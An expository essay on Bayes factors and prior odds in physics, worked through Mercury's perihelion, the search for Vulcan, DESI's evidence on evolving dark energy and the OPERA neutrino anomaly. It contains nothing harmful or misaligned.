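Without an adjustable part, Newton's theory predicts an unexplained advance of zero. The measurement is 20.8 sigma from zero and 0.65 sigma from Einstein's value, so the bell-curve formula gives a ratio of about 10⁹⁴ to 1 in favour of Einstein's theory. The exponent is not reliable, because converting the probable error without rounding gives a sigma of 2.08, which lowers the ratio to about 10⁸⁷. Astronomers in 1921 had little interest in this comparison, because Newton's defenders agreed that something was missing from the calculation.

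They suggested that there might be an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, or a ring of matter around the Sun, or that the Sun might be slightly flattened. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb proposed that gravity might weaken with a power of distance slightly different from 2. Each proposal had a quantity that its supporters could adjust until the calculated advance matched the observed one. With that quantity set to give exactly 41.6, the maximised ratio is 1.2 to 1 in favour of Newton.

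To calculate a Bayes factor, Jefferys and Berger had to decide how probable each possible advance would have been under an adjustable Newtonian theory, before astronomers measured it. They chose a bell curve centred on zero, because Newton's theory had worked so well elsewhere that small departures were more credible than large ones. They gave it a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds, because anything that disturbed Mercury by as much as 100 would also have disturbed Venus, the Earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice.

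The measuring error increases this curve's standard deviation slightly, to √(50² + 2²), or 50.04. The density at 41.6 is then 0.0056 per arcsecond, while Einstein's theory gives 0.16. The Bayes factor is 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein's theory.

The likelihood ratio of about 28.6 combines two effects. The adjustable theory's best value fits Poor's figure 1.24 times better than Einstein's prediction does. Averaging over the prior then reduces the theory's likelihood by a factor of about 35 from that best value, because the prior puts only about 3% of its probability in the narrow range of advances that would fit the figure. The ratio is the second factor divided by the first.

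The choice of 50 looks arbitrary, so Jefferys and Berger worked out the Bayes factor for every other width too. The same calculation gives these values:

| Standard deviation of the prior (arcseconds per century) | Bayes factor, Einstein to adjustable Newton |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 69 to 1 |
| 41.55 | 27.8 to 1 |
| 50 | 28.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 44 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 405 to 1 |

A narrow prior makes an advance of 41.6 improbable, and a wide one spreads the probability over too many other values. Among bell curves centred on zero, the one most favourable to Newton's theory gives a likelihood ratio of 27.76 to 1 against it.

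Jefferys and Berger also dropped the assumption of a bell curve. For any prior that is symmetric about zero and falls away on both sides, they give a lower limit on the Bayes factor:

√(2/π) · [D_N + √(2 ln(D_N + 1.2))] · exp(−D_E² / 2)

D_N and D_E are the distances in sigmas from zero and from Einstein's prediction, respectively. When D_N is 20.8 and D_E is 0.65, the limit is 15 to 1. A prior that is flat from about −46 to +46 and zero outside that range comes very close to this limit.

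The symmetric priors give half of their probability to a perihelion that moves backwards, whereas a planet or ring inside Mercury's orbit would push it forwards. If we keep only the positive half of each prior, its density doubles, so 28.6 falls to 14.3 and the limit of 15 falls to about 7.5. These values still favour Einstein, but only moderately, and they are far below 10⁹⁴.

The likelihood under Einstein's theory also needs some care. Will recounts that Einstein used Mercury to filter his early theories and rejected a 1912 draft because it gave the wrong advance. The final theory had no adjustable parameter, but Einstein chose it knowing what advance it had to give. The prediction also depends on the Sun being almost perfectly round. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and his colleagues claimed that the Sun was flat enough to cause 4 of the 43 arcseconds. That would have left about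 39, which agreed with a theory Dicke had helped to develop and not with Einstein's. Later measurements put the contribution of the Sun's flattening at about 0.03 arcseconds.

### The search for Vulcan

The Bayes factor of 28.6 doesn't take into account that nobody found Vulcan. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, adds the failed search to the calculation, using somewhat different figures for the orbit. The measured advance is 43 arcseconds with a sigma of 0.5, and Einstein's prediction matches it exactly. The prior for the advance that Vulcan might cause is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds.

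Before the search, these figures give a Bayes factor of about 400 to 1 in favour of Einstein. Costa then treats the search as a second measurement of Vulcan's effect, with a result of zero and a sigma of 5. Combining it with the prior narrows the range of effects that Vulcan could still have:

1/τ² = 1/20² + 1/5²

The new standard deviation, τ, is 4.85 arcseconds, or 4.88 including the error of the orbital measurement. An advance of 43 arcseconds is now 8.8 standard deviations from zero. Costa gives the density at that value as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ and the Bayes factor as about 6 × 10¹⁷. Repeating the arithmetic with the same inputs gives a density of 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁸ and a Bayes factor of 7.5 × 10¹⁷. The calculation also omits a factor of about 4 in Einstein's favour, which arises because a search is more likely to find nothing if Vulcan does not exist.

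These corrections are trivial compared with the effect of the sigma of 5, which is an assumption about how sensitive the searches were.

| Sigma of the search (arcseconds per century) | Bayes factor, Einstein to Newton with Vulcan |
|---|---|
| No search | 400 to 1 |
| 20 | 2,900 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 million to 1 |
| 5 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 3 | about 10⁴⁵ to 1 |

Doubling the sigma from 5 to 10 divides the Bayes factor by 400 billion. Widening the prior from 20 to 50 divides it by less than 7, because the search has already excluded most of the values the prior allowed. Using Jefferys and Berger's sigma of 2.0 for the orbit, instead of 0.5, still gives a Bayes factor of about 10¹⁵.

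The large values also depend on the assumption that the search's errors follow a bell curve. An undetected Vulcan that caused the whole advance would require an error of 8.6 sigma, which a bell curve makes almost impossible. But real searches can also fail because astronomers look in the wrong place or because the matter is too dispersed to see. Suppose there was one chance in a million that the search would have found nothing whether or not Vulcan existed. The Bayes factor would then be about 400 million to 1, even with a sigma of 5. The failed search was strong evidence against Vulcan, but the 17 zeros come from assuming a bell curve.

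### The most that a discrepancy can show

If measurement errors are Gaussian and a theory's prediction is z sigma from the measured value, the likelihood ratio against that theory is at most exp(z²/2), which occurs when the rival predicts the measured value exactly. The Bayes factor in favour of a rival with an adjustable parameter has the same upper limit, because it averages the likelihood over the parameter's possible values, including those that fit less well.

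A two-sigma result has a p-value of about 0.046, which counts as significant in many fields, but it can favour a rival of this kind by a likelihood ratio of at most 7.4 to 1.

Few rivals predict a result exactly without having seen it. There is a lower and more realistic bound that starts from the p-value. Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, use it to compare the two kinds of statistics:

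Bayes factor against the theory ≤ −1 / (e · p · ln p), for p below 1/e

This bound is close to what we get if we give the rival a bell-curve prior centred on the simple theory's prediction and choose the width that most favours it. The bound cannot hold for every conceivable rival, because a rival that predicts the result exactly exceeds it.

| Discrepancy | p-value | Ceiling for any rival | Bound from the p-value | Best bell-curve prior |
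|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 0.046 | 7.4 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 3 sigma | 0.0027 | 90 to 1 | 23 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 4 sigma | 0.00006 | 3,000 to 1 | 600 to 1 | 450 to 1 |
| 5 sigma | 0.0000006 | 270,000 to 1 | 45,000 to 1 | 33,000 to 1 |

These are the most favourable figures for the rival. The same discrepancy can also produce a Bayes factor in favour of the theory it seems to contradict, and these figures don't limit how strong that support can be.

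### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose Galileo's rival expects the true landing time to differ from Galileo's prediction by an unknown amount. His prior for the difference is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 second. They time one drop, then average 100 drops, then 10,000, then a million. The errors are independent, so sigma shrinks with the square root of the number of drops. Each time, the average is exactly three sigma from Galileo's prediction.

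For this kind of prior, Costa gives a formula for the Bayes factor in favour of the rival:

Bayes factor = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) · exp[ z²λ / (2(1 + λ)) ]

Here λ is the square of the prior's standard deviation divided by the square of sigma, and z is 3 throughout.

| Drops | Sigma | Difference from Galileo's prediction | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 8.6 to 1 for the rival |
| 100 | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 1.1 to 1 for Galileo |
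| 10,000 | 0.001 s | 0.003 s | 11 to 1 for Galileo |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 s | 0.0003 s | 111 to 1 for Galileo |

The p-value is 0.0027 in every row, so a physicist who looked only at p-values would reject Galileo's theory with equal confidence each time. The Bayes factor, however, goes from fairly good evidence against the theory to strong evidence for it. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, after Harold Jeffreys and Dennis Lindley.

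The paradox is less puzzling given that the rival expected a difference of about a second, and the difference after a million drops is 0.0003 seconds. Galileo's theory makes this result improbable, but the rival's theory makes it even less probable. If the rival had expected a difference of about 0.001 seconds, the same million drops would favour his theory over Galileo's by 8.6 to 1. So the last row is evidence against a large difference of unknown size, but not against every small one.

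Bayesians and frequentists each cite the paradox against the other. Frequentists object that widening the prior can make the same data support the simple theory as strongly as one likes. Bayesians object that a p-value can lead to a theory's rejection even when the only available rival does worse. In a companion paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), Ong, Yallup and Handley describe the paradox more as a sign that the two methods answer different questions than as a paradox. The methods now give conflicting results about a possible discovery in cosmology, so cosmologists have to decide which question they are asking.

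### Is dark energy changing?

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. In their standard model its density never changes. To test this, they describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and let w vary with the size of the universe:

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its size today. Constant dark energy corresponds to w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. Changing dark energy is a composite hypothesis with w₀ and wₐ as two extra parameters. The two models share six other adjustable parameters, which make much less difference to the comparison.

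The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) survey uses a telescope in Arizona to map galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a standard length in the distribution of galaxies, and DESI uses it to measure the history of the universe's expansion. The DESI team combined its second set of data with the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can observe, and one of three catalogues of exploding stars. The team reported its results in sigmas, and Ong and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the same combinations. The log Bayes factors here are natural logarithms, and positive values favour dark energy that changes over time.

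| Data combined with DESI | Improvement in chi-squared | DESI's significance | Log Bayes factor | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave background | 12.5 | 3.1 sigma | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 10.7 | 2.8 sigma | −1.70 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 17.4 | 3.8 sigma | +1.37 | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| The same, with DES-SN5YR supernovae | 21.0 | 4.2 sigma | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for changing |

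In the first row, the best values of w₀ and wₐ lower chi-squared by 12.5, so the maximised ratio is exp(6.25), or about 520 to 1. By Wilks' theorem, the p-value is about 1 in 520, which corresponds to 3.1 sigma. Ong and colleagues start from almost the same improvement in fit but get a ratio of 1.8 to 1 in the opposite direction. Averaging over the prior therefore reduces the ratio by a factor of about 900.

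Part of that reduction would occur with almost any prior that nobody had tuned to the data. Suppose we use a bell curve centred on constant dark energy, give it the same shape as the region of uncertainty in the data, and choose the width that most favours changing dark energy. The Bayes factor is then 30 to 1, which equals the bound from the p-value for two parameters. Averaging over such a prior therefore reduces the ratio from 520 to at most 30, a factor of at least 17. The remaining factor of 54, from 30 to 1 in favour to 1.8 to 1 against, comes from the particular prior that Ong and colleagues used, which is flat from −3 to 1 for w₀ and from −3 to 2 for wₐ.

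They took those ranges from the DESI team and did not choose them to make changing dark energy look bad. The team's own study, *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), also reports log Bayes factors, which are −0.66 with Pantheon+, +3.03 with Union3 and +4.88 with DES-SN5YR. It splits each one into the average improvement in fit and the penalty for flexibility. The penalty is about 5 each time, while the fit improves by 4.5, 7.8 and 9.4. The supernova catalogues therefore give different results because of the data, not the prior.

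The DESI team acknowledges that a wider prior would favour constant dark energy, but argues that it would have to be absurdly wide. With DES-SN5YR, both ranges would need to be more than ten times wider to reverse the result. This is consistent with the team's log Bayes factor of 4.88, or 132 to 1. The Bayes factor falls in proportion to the area of a flat prior, so each range would have to grow about 11.5 times to bring it to 1. With Ong and colleagues' figure of 28 to 1, about 5 times would be enough. The two teams use the same ranges, but their Bayes factors differ by a factor of nearly 5, so the prior is not the only source of uncertainty.

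This defence works for the strongest result, but not for the one from DESI and the microwave background alone. There the Bayes factor is only 1.8 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy, and a flat prior with half the area would reverse it, provided it still covered the values that fit well. Such a ratio is hardly evidence for constant dark energy, but it does show that a 3.1 sigma result need not be good evidence for changing dark energy.

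A flat prior is also only one way to express ignorance about w₀ and wₐ. Layton, Hall and Robertson (2026), in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*, replaced it with one that Jeffreys proposed in 1946, which gives more weight to regions where a small change in the parameters greatly changes the predictions. Its advantage over a flat prior is that it gives the same answer if someone rewrites the theory in terms of different parameters.

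For DES-SN5YR, the log Bayes factor was +3.65 under the flat prior, or 38 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time, and −5.52 under the Jeffreys prior, or 250 to 1 against it. The best estimates of w₀ and wₐ hardly changed. Layton and colleagues trace the reversal to the penalty for flexibility, which rose from about 4 to about 13. The result under the Jeffreys prior was also less sensitive to the prior's limits. Narrowing them to −1 to 0 for w₀ and −1 to 1 for wₐ changed the log marginal likelihood by 0.1, compared with 1.36 under the flat prior.

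Stability is not enough reason to accept the 250 to 1. The Jeffreys prior puts the most weight near w₀ = 0 and wₐ = 0, where dark energy would behave like ordinary matter and the expansion would not be speeding up. Cosmologists introduced dark energy to explain the acceleration, so few would have expected those values. The prior therefore penalises the theory heavily for possibilities that its supporters never took seriously. It also depends on the experiment, because it gives more weight to the parameter values that the instruments can distinguish best. Layton and colleagues conclude that no one should quote a Bayes factor here without its prior. They do not claim that the Jeffreys prior is the right one or that their result rules out changing dark energy.

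One solution would be to take the prior from physics. *How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) argues that a flat prior is "far from neutral" and that tentative detections like this one are especially sensitive to it. But physical theories do not all lead to the same conclusion. The DESI team tested thawing dark energy models, in which a field stays frozen for most of cosmic history and then begins to change. These models are physically well motivated, but they improve chi-squared by only 2.9 to 13.2, depending on the supernova data used, compared with 10.7 to 21.0 when w₀ and wₐ are free to vary.

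Another family, called mirage dark energy, ties the two parameters together by the rule wₐ = −3.66(1 + w₀). It has only one extra parameter and improves chi-squared by 10.5 to 20.7, almost as much as two free parameters do. Eric Linder described it in 2007, so he did not devise the rule to fit DESI's data. A theory that fits nearly as well with less freedom should receive a smaller penalty. Chaudhary, Capozziello and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence for evolving dark energy from DESI DR2 BAO*, compared several such families and found that only the mirage models had inconclusive to moderate Bayesian support in every combination of data. However, no one has a convincing physical mechanism for them. How much we penalise "changing dark energy" therefore depends on which version of it we had in mind before the data arrived.

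Ong and colleagues defend the Bayesian reading by arguing that a p-value does not measure whether changing dark energy makes the data more probable. They regard the sensitivity to the prior as a useful safeguard, because a more flexible theory then needs stronger data. They point out that particle physicists get similar protection by requiring five sigma. They also checked the p-value for DESI's data alone by simulating a million sets of measurements, and got 0.066 instead of the 0.093 given by the standard approximation. This slightly strengthened the case against constant dark energy, from 1.7 to 1.8 sigma, but the log Bayes factor of −1.47 still favoured constant dark energy.

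An advantage of the DESI team's approach is that its sigmas do not depend on ranges for w₀ and wₐ, which no physical theory supplies. The team also reconstructed the history of dark energy by methods that do not assume the formula for w, and found similar departures from a constant. On this view, the significance is a reason to look for a better theory, even if the two-parameter formula is a poor candidate for one. That is a reasonable use of a p-value, but it does not show that the data favour changing dark energy over a constant by anything like 520 to 1.

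The largest change in the Bayes factor so far has come from recalibrating the data. Ong and colleagues found that DESI and the DES-SN5YR supernovae disagreed by 2.95 sigma if dark energy is constant. Letting dark energy vary removed most of the conflict, which is why the Bayes factor was so high. The Dark Energy Survey, which had produced the supernova catalogue, then recalibrated it with additional standard stars and a more flexible calibration model, and the disagreement with DESI fell to 1.96 sigma. When the supernovae were combined with DESI and the microwave background, the log Bayes factor fell from +3.32 to −0.30, which is 1.3 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy. To get the same drop from the prior alone, Ong and colleagues would have had to make each parameter's range about six times wider.

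After the recalibration, the frequentist signal remained but fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma in the survey's own analysis, according to Chaudhary and colleagues. Bayesian analyses of the recalibrated supernovae range from 1.3 to 1 for constant dark energy (Ong and colleagues) to 5 to 1 for changing dark energy (the survey's own analysis). Layton and colleagues, using a flat prior, found 1.4 to 1 for changing dark energy. They also report that Unite, a newer catalogue combining the Pantheon+ and DES-SN5YR supernovae, gives 3.1 sigma but only weak Bayesian evidence that dark energy is changing.

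## From prior odds to posterior odds

To work out how probable it is that dark energy is changing, we need the prior odds as well as the Bayes factors for changing dark energy. The prior odds are the probability of one theory divided by that of its rival before we take the data into account. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which are the ratio of the two probabilities after we take the data into account.

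For two theories A and B and a result x, the rule takes three lines to derive:

P(A | x) · P(x) = P(x | A) · P(A)

P(B | x) · P(x) = P(x | B) · P(B)

P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(A) / P(B)] · [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

Each side of the first line is the probability that theory A is true and the result is x. The second line gives the same probability for theory B. Dividing the first line by the second gives the third, the odds form of Bayes' rule. This removes P(x), the overall probability of the result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as usually difficult and sometimes impossible to assess. If either theory has adjustable parameters, the Bayes factor replaces the likelihood ratio.

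We can check this with the medical test described earlier. One person in 1,000 has the disorder, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A positive result is 99/5, or 19.8, times as probable in someone who has the disorder as in someone who doesn't. The posterior odds are therefore 19.8 to 999, or about 1 to 50. This is a probability of about 2%, the same as we found by counting patients.

Odds of k to 1 correspond to a probability of k/(k + 1) if the two theories are the only candidates. The table gives the probability of a theory after a result that favours it.

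| Prior odds on the theory | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
| 1 to 100 | 9% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 50% |

A ratio of 1,000 can leave a theory almost certainly true or almost certainly false, depending on where it started.

### Weight of evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is called the weight of evidence, and Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, states the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the term "weight of evidence" in 1878, before the modern theory existed, and *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces likelihood ratios to Johann Lambert in 1760.

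The ban and the deciban, two units of evidence, come from wartime codebreaking. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing added up evidence for and against hypotheses about enemy ciphers. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, told him that the method was essentially an application of Bayes' theorem, and Turing answered, "I suppose so". The codebreakers wrote their scores on sheets printed in the town of Banbury, so Turing called a factor of 10 a "ban". A deciban is a tenth of a ban, or a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was roughly the smallest change in evidence that a person can notice.

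A factor of 2 is about 3 decibans, a factor of 5 is about 7 and a factor of 20 is about 13. The unit is the bit (about 3 decibans) for logarithms to base 2, and the natural ban (about 4.3 decibans) for natural logarithms. The log Bayes factors for dark energy were in natural bans, so the +3.32 that Ong and colleagues found before the supernova recalibration is about 14 decibans.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one-third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that it is loaded, which adds about 3 decibans. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5, which subtracts about 1. If 25 throws include 10 sixes, the total is 30 − 15 = 15 decibans, a likelihood ratio of about 32 to 1 in favour of the die being loaded. The exact ratio is about 36 to 1, so the rounded scores are good enough for most purposes.

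The same addition gives the number of ordinary results needed to overcome a very low prior. In Arbital's story, Aristotle accepts that the stopwatch favours Galileo's theory by 4.5 to 1, but he objects that hundreds of other theories with precise numbers and squares in them would be just as complicated. He therefore imagines starting Galileo's theory 20 bits below his own, about a million to one against. A ratio of 4.5 is 6.5 decibans, and a million is 60. Nine such results leave the odds at 0.76 to 1, still slightly against Galileo, and the tenth brings them to 3.4 to 1 in his favour. It takes 13 results to reach a probability of 99%. These figures are correct only if the results are independent, which they would not be if the same slow watch timed every drop.

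### Verbal scales

Several statisticians have attached verbal labels to ranges of the Bayes factor. Harold Jeffreys proposed the first widely used scale, with boundaries at half-powers of ten, rounded to 3 and 30 in the table. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, used fewer grades and raised the thresholds for the stronger ones. Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers kept Jeffreys' boundaries but changed his labels (StatLect, *Jeffreys scale*).

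| Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Barely worth mentioning | Barely worth mentioning | Anecdotal |
| 3 to 10 | Substantial | Positive | Moderate |
| 10 to 20 | Strong | Positive | Strong |
| 20 to 30 | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| 30 to 100 | Very strong | Strong | Very strong |
| 100 to 150 | Decisive | Strong | Extreme |
| Over 150 | Decisive | Very strong | Extreme |

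The DESI team's ratio of 132 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy is "decisive" in the second column but only "strong" in the third. Neither label applied after the supernovae were recalibrated.

These boundaries are conventions. Jeffreys' choice makes some sense because, as Good points out, he always assumed prior odds of 1 to 1. A ratio of 100 then gives the theory a probability of 99%, which many people would call decisive. With prior odds of one to a million, the same ratio gives a probability of only 0.01%. How much evidence is enough also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A doctor choosing a treatment may have to act on a ratio that a physicist would consider too low to publish.

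Physicists' five-sigma rule is also a convention. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) attributes it to experience with underestimated errors and with chance fluctuations found by searching in many places. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (2013) proposes a different threshold for each search. It suggests 3 sigma for the production of single top quarks, which would surprise nobody, 5 for the Higgs boson and 7 for supersymmetry, a theory that predicts a partner for every known particle. The largest likelihood ratio a discrepancy can give rises from 90 to 1 at 3 sigma to about 40 billion to 1 at 7. Low prior odds explain only part of this difference, because the proposed thresholds also allow for systematic errors and the number of places searched.

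### Where prior odds come from

In medicine, prior odds can come from counting how many people have a disorder. The prior odds between physical theories have to come from arguments, because we have no population of universes in which to count how often a theory such as general relativity is true.

One such argument is past success. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where Newton's theory implied an unseen planet must be disturbing Uranus. When Mercury also departed from its calculated path, they had good reason to think another unseen planet more probable than a failure of Newton's law. Another argument is simplicity. If a million equally complicated theories are available, they can't all have a probability of 1%, and Aristotle's 20-bit penalty is a rough way of dividing the probability among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions whether a theory is ad hoc and whether it offers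 a reasonable causal mechanism.

A theory also has to fit what we know from other experiments. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the example of a result that appears to show that energy isn't conserved. Energy conservation has passed so many tests that the likelihood ratio would have to be enormous before physicists believed the result, or were even willing to publish it.

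These arguments rarely produce an exact prior probability, and philosophers disagree about what a prior probability is. For John Maynard Keynes and Jeffreys, it measures how far the available reasons support a theory, so two people with the same information should agree on it. For Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, it is one person's degree of belief. The rules of probability require that person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, but do not fix their starting values. The odds form of Bayes' rule works the same way on either view.

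People who agree about the facts can still have trouble deciding which of them belong in the prior. Good discusses a criminal trial. The accused has a tiny initial probability of guilt if we treat him as a random inhabitant of the world, and a much larger one if we start from the fact that he lives in the village where the crime took place. We may count where he lives in the prior or in the likelihood ratio, but not in both. Good suggests splitting the evidence into pieces and checking that different ways of combining them give consistent answers.

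Strong evidence can bring people with very different prior odds close to agreement. Suppose one physicist gives a new theory even odds and another gives it odds of 1 to 1,000. After a result that favours the theory by 10 to 1, the first gives the theory a probability of 91% and the second 1%. If the result instead favours it by 100,000 to 1, the probabilities are 99.999% and 99%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 1,000, as they always will, but for most purposes the two physicists now agree. Savage said in a lecture on statistical inference that part of the subject is explaining how people "often acquire practically identical opinions in the light of evidence".

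The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a general condition for this kind of agreement. If nobody thinks theory B is more than K times as probable as theory A, a likelihood ratio of more than K/ε in favour of A brings B's probability below ε for everyone. With K at 1,000 and ε at 1%, the ratio must exceed 100,000, which takes a discrepancy of at least 4.8 sigma. The condition doesn't cover anyone who gave A a probability of zero, and it requires everyone to accept the same likelihoods. Two people who disagree about whether an instrument works may disagree more about the theories as the readings come in.

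A scientist who reports only the likelihood ratio does not have to defend a prior. Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, thought that this gave "only a superficial appearance of objectivity", because an inexperienced reader may think the theory more probable than the scientist does. He proposed that the scientist also say something about the initial probability.

### Theories nobody has thought of

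The odds between two theories determine their probabilities only if no other theory could be true. Data from the 4-inch telescope at Sobral favoured Einstein's prediction over the Newtonian one by 80 million to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that someone had initially given each theory a probability of 45% and left 10% for all other theories of light and gravity, including those nobody had formulated. The probability of the Newtonian theory would now be negligible, but the probability of Einstein's would depend on how probable the other theories made those data.

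If the other theories spread their probability evenly over deflections from 0 to 3 arcseconds, the measured 1.98 has a probability density of 0.33 per arcsecond under them and 0.98 under Einstein's theory. Einstein's theory then has a posterior probability of 93%. If the other theories had all predicted exactly 1.98, the density under them would be 2.2 and the posterior probability of Einstein's theory would be 67%. The odds for Einstein's theory over Newton's are 80 million to 1 in both cases.

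Nobody can calculate how probable an unformulated theory makes a result, so better measurement does not remove this uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that a comparison between known theories can show that one of them is very improbable, but not that the remaining one is very probable, because setting aside some probability for unknown theories can only lower the probability of a known one. Doctors have the same difficulty with diseases that medicine has not yet identified, though they have some idea of how often the known diagnoses turn out to be right.

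### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

A third possibility need not be a new theory. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, very light particles that pass easily through rock, had apparently travelled faster than light from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos had covered the 730 kilometres in 60.7 nanoseconds less than light would need. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty 7.4. Together they give a sigma of 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was 6.0 sigma from what relativity predicts.

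The team could not time each neutrino's flight individually. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a target in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, more than 100 times as long as the effect, and nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. The team therefore compared the arrival times of some 16,000 neutrinos with the shape of the proton bursts and looked for the shift that gave the best match. They also had to know the distance to within 20 centimetres and synchronise clocks in two countries to within a few nanoseconds.

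The three hypotheses are that relativity is right and the timing is sound, that neutrinos can travel faster than light, and that relativity is right but the timing has an unnoticed fault. Only the first gives a definite prediction. For faster-than-light neutrinos, we assume that any early arrival from 0 to 100 nanoseconds was equally probable, because an earlier accelerator experiment had limited the effect to about 98 nanoseconds over this distance. A hidden fault could shift the time in either direction, so we spread its effect evenly from −100 to +100 nanoseconds. These ranges and the priors in the table are illustrative.

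| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Density of the result (per nanosecond) | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity, sound timing | 99% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001% |
| Faster-than-light neutrinos | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Relativity, unnoticed timing fault | 1% | 0.005 | 99.98% |

The result favours faster-than-light neutrinos over relativity with sound timing by about 16 million to 1. This outweighs prior odds of a million to one against, so someone who considered only those two hypotheses would give faster-than-light neutrinos a probability of 94%. Once we include the timing fault, it has nearly all the posterior probability. The data favour faster-than-light neutrinos over a fault by 2 to 1, because a fault might instead have made the neutrinos look late. But the prior probability of a fault was 10,000 times as high, so the posterior odds favour a fault over faster-than-light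 neutrinos by 5,000 to 1.

The conclusion does not depend much on the 1% prior for a fault. With the same prior for faster-than-light neutrinos, a fault remains the more probable explanation unless its prior is below two in a million. A prior that low would require extraordinary confidence in a chain of cables, clocks and satellite receivers. Someone who kept the 1% but gave faster-than-light neutrinos a prior of one in a thousand would still favour a fault by 5 to 1.

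Physicists seem to have reasoned in much this way. Amelino-Camelia (2012), in *Phenomenology of Philosophy of Science*, recalls that he and his colleagues put the odds against OPERA at about ten thousand to one. They based this partly on experience, as he estimates that only one in a thousand truly shocking results survives further scrutiny, and partly on what they knew about neutrinos. Neutrinos from a supernova in 1987 had travelled at the speed of light to within about two parts in a billion, while OPERA's excess was 25 parts in a million. The supernova neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, so both results could be right only if speed depended on energy in a rather contrived way. Calculations also showed that such an excess would disturb other particle processes that experimenters had already measured.

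Physicists nevertheless wrote more than 200 papers on the anomaly in six months. Amelino-Camelia explains that many of them preferred one chance in ten thousand of contributing to a major discovery to the certainty of doing sound but marginal work. The number of people working on a theory is therefore a poor guide to how probable they think it is.

Critics first suspected an error in the statistical matching of neutrinos to long proton bursts. Within weeks, CERN responded by producing bursts only 3 nanoseconds long, so that each neutrino could be traced to a single burst. The neutrinos still appeared to arrive early, which ruled out a matching error. However, the new run used the same clocks, and a fault in them would produce the same result. The repeat therefore did nothing to distinguish a clock fault from faster-than-light neutrinos.

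The team began checking the clocks in December 2011 and reported the results in the revised version of their paper. An 8.3-kilometre fibre-optic cable carried the time signal from a satellite receiver on the surface to the underground clock. Its connector was not properly screwed in, so less light reached the clock and the signal registered about 73 nanoseconds late, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive too early. A second fault had the opposite effect. The clock's oscillator ran slightly fast and added as much as 74 nanoseconds to a recorded time, depending on where the event fell in a 0.6-second cycle.

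The team also had to show that the connector had been loose while they were collecting the data. They used muons, particles from cosmic-ray showers, that had crossed both OPERA and a second detector about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when the technicians reconnected the cable. The team had collected all of the neutrino data between those dates.

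With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 and a systematic one of about 8, which is 0.6 sigma from relativity's prediction. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) also reported a dedicated run from May 2012 with improved timing. In that run the neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 0.4 and 3.0. If we keep the range of 0 to 100 nanoseconds for faster-than-light neutrinos, the new result favours relativity by about 22 to 1. The ratio is modest because the range includes excesses too small for the experiment to detect. An excess as large as the one announced in 2011 would be about 20 sigma from the new result.

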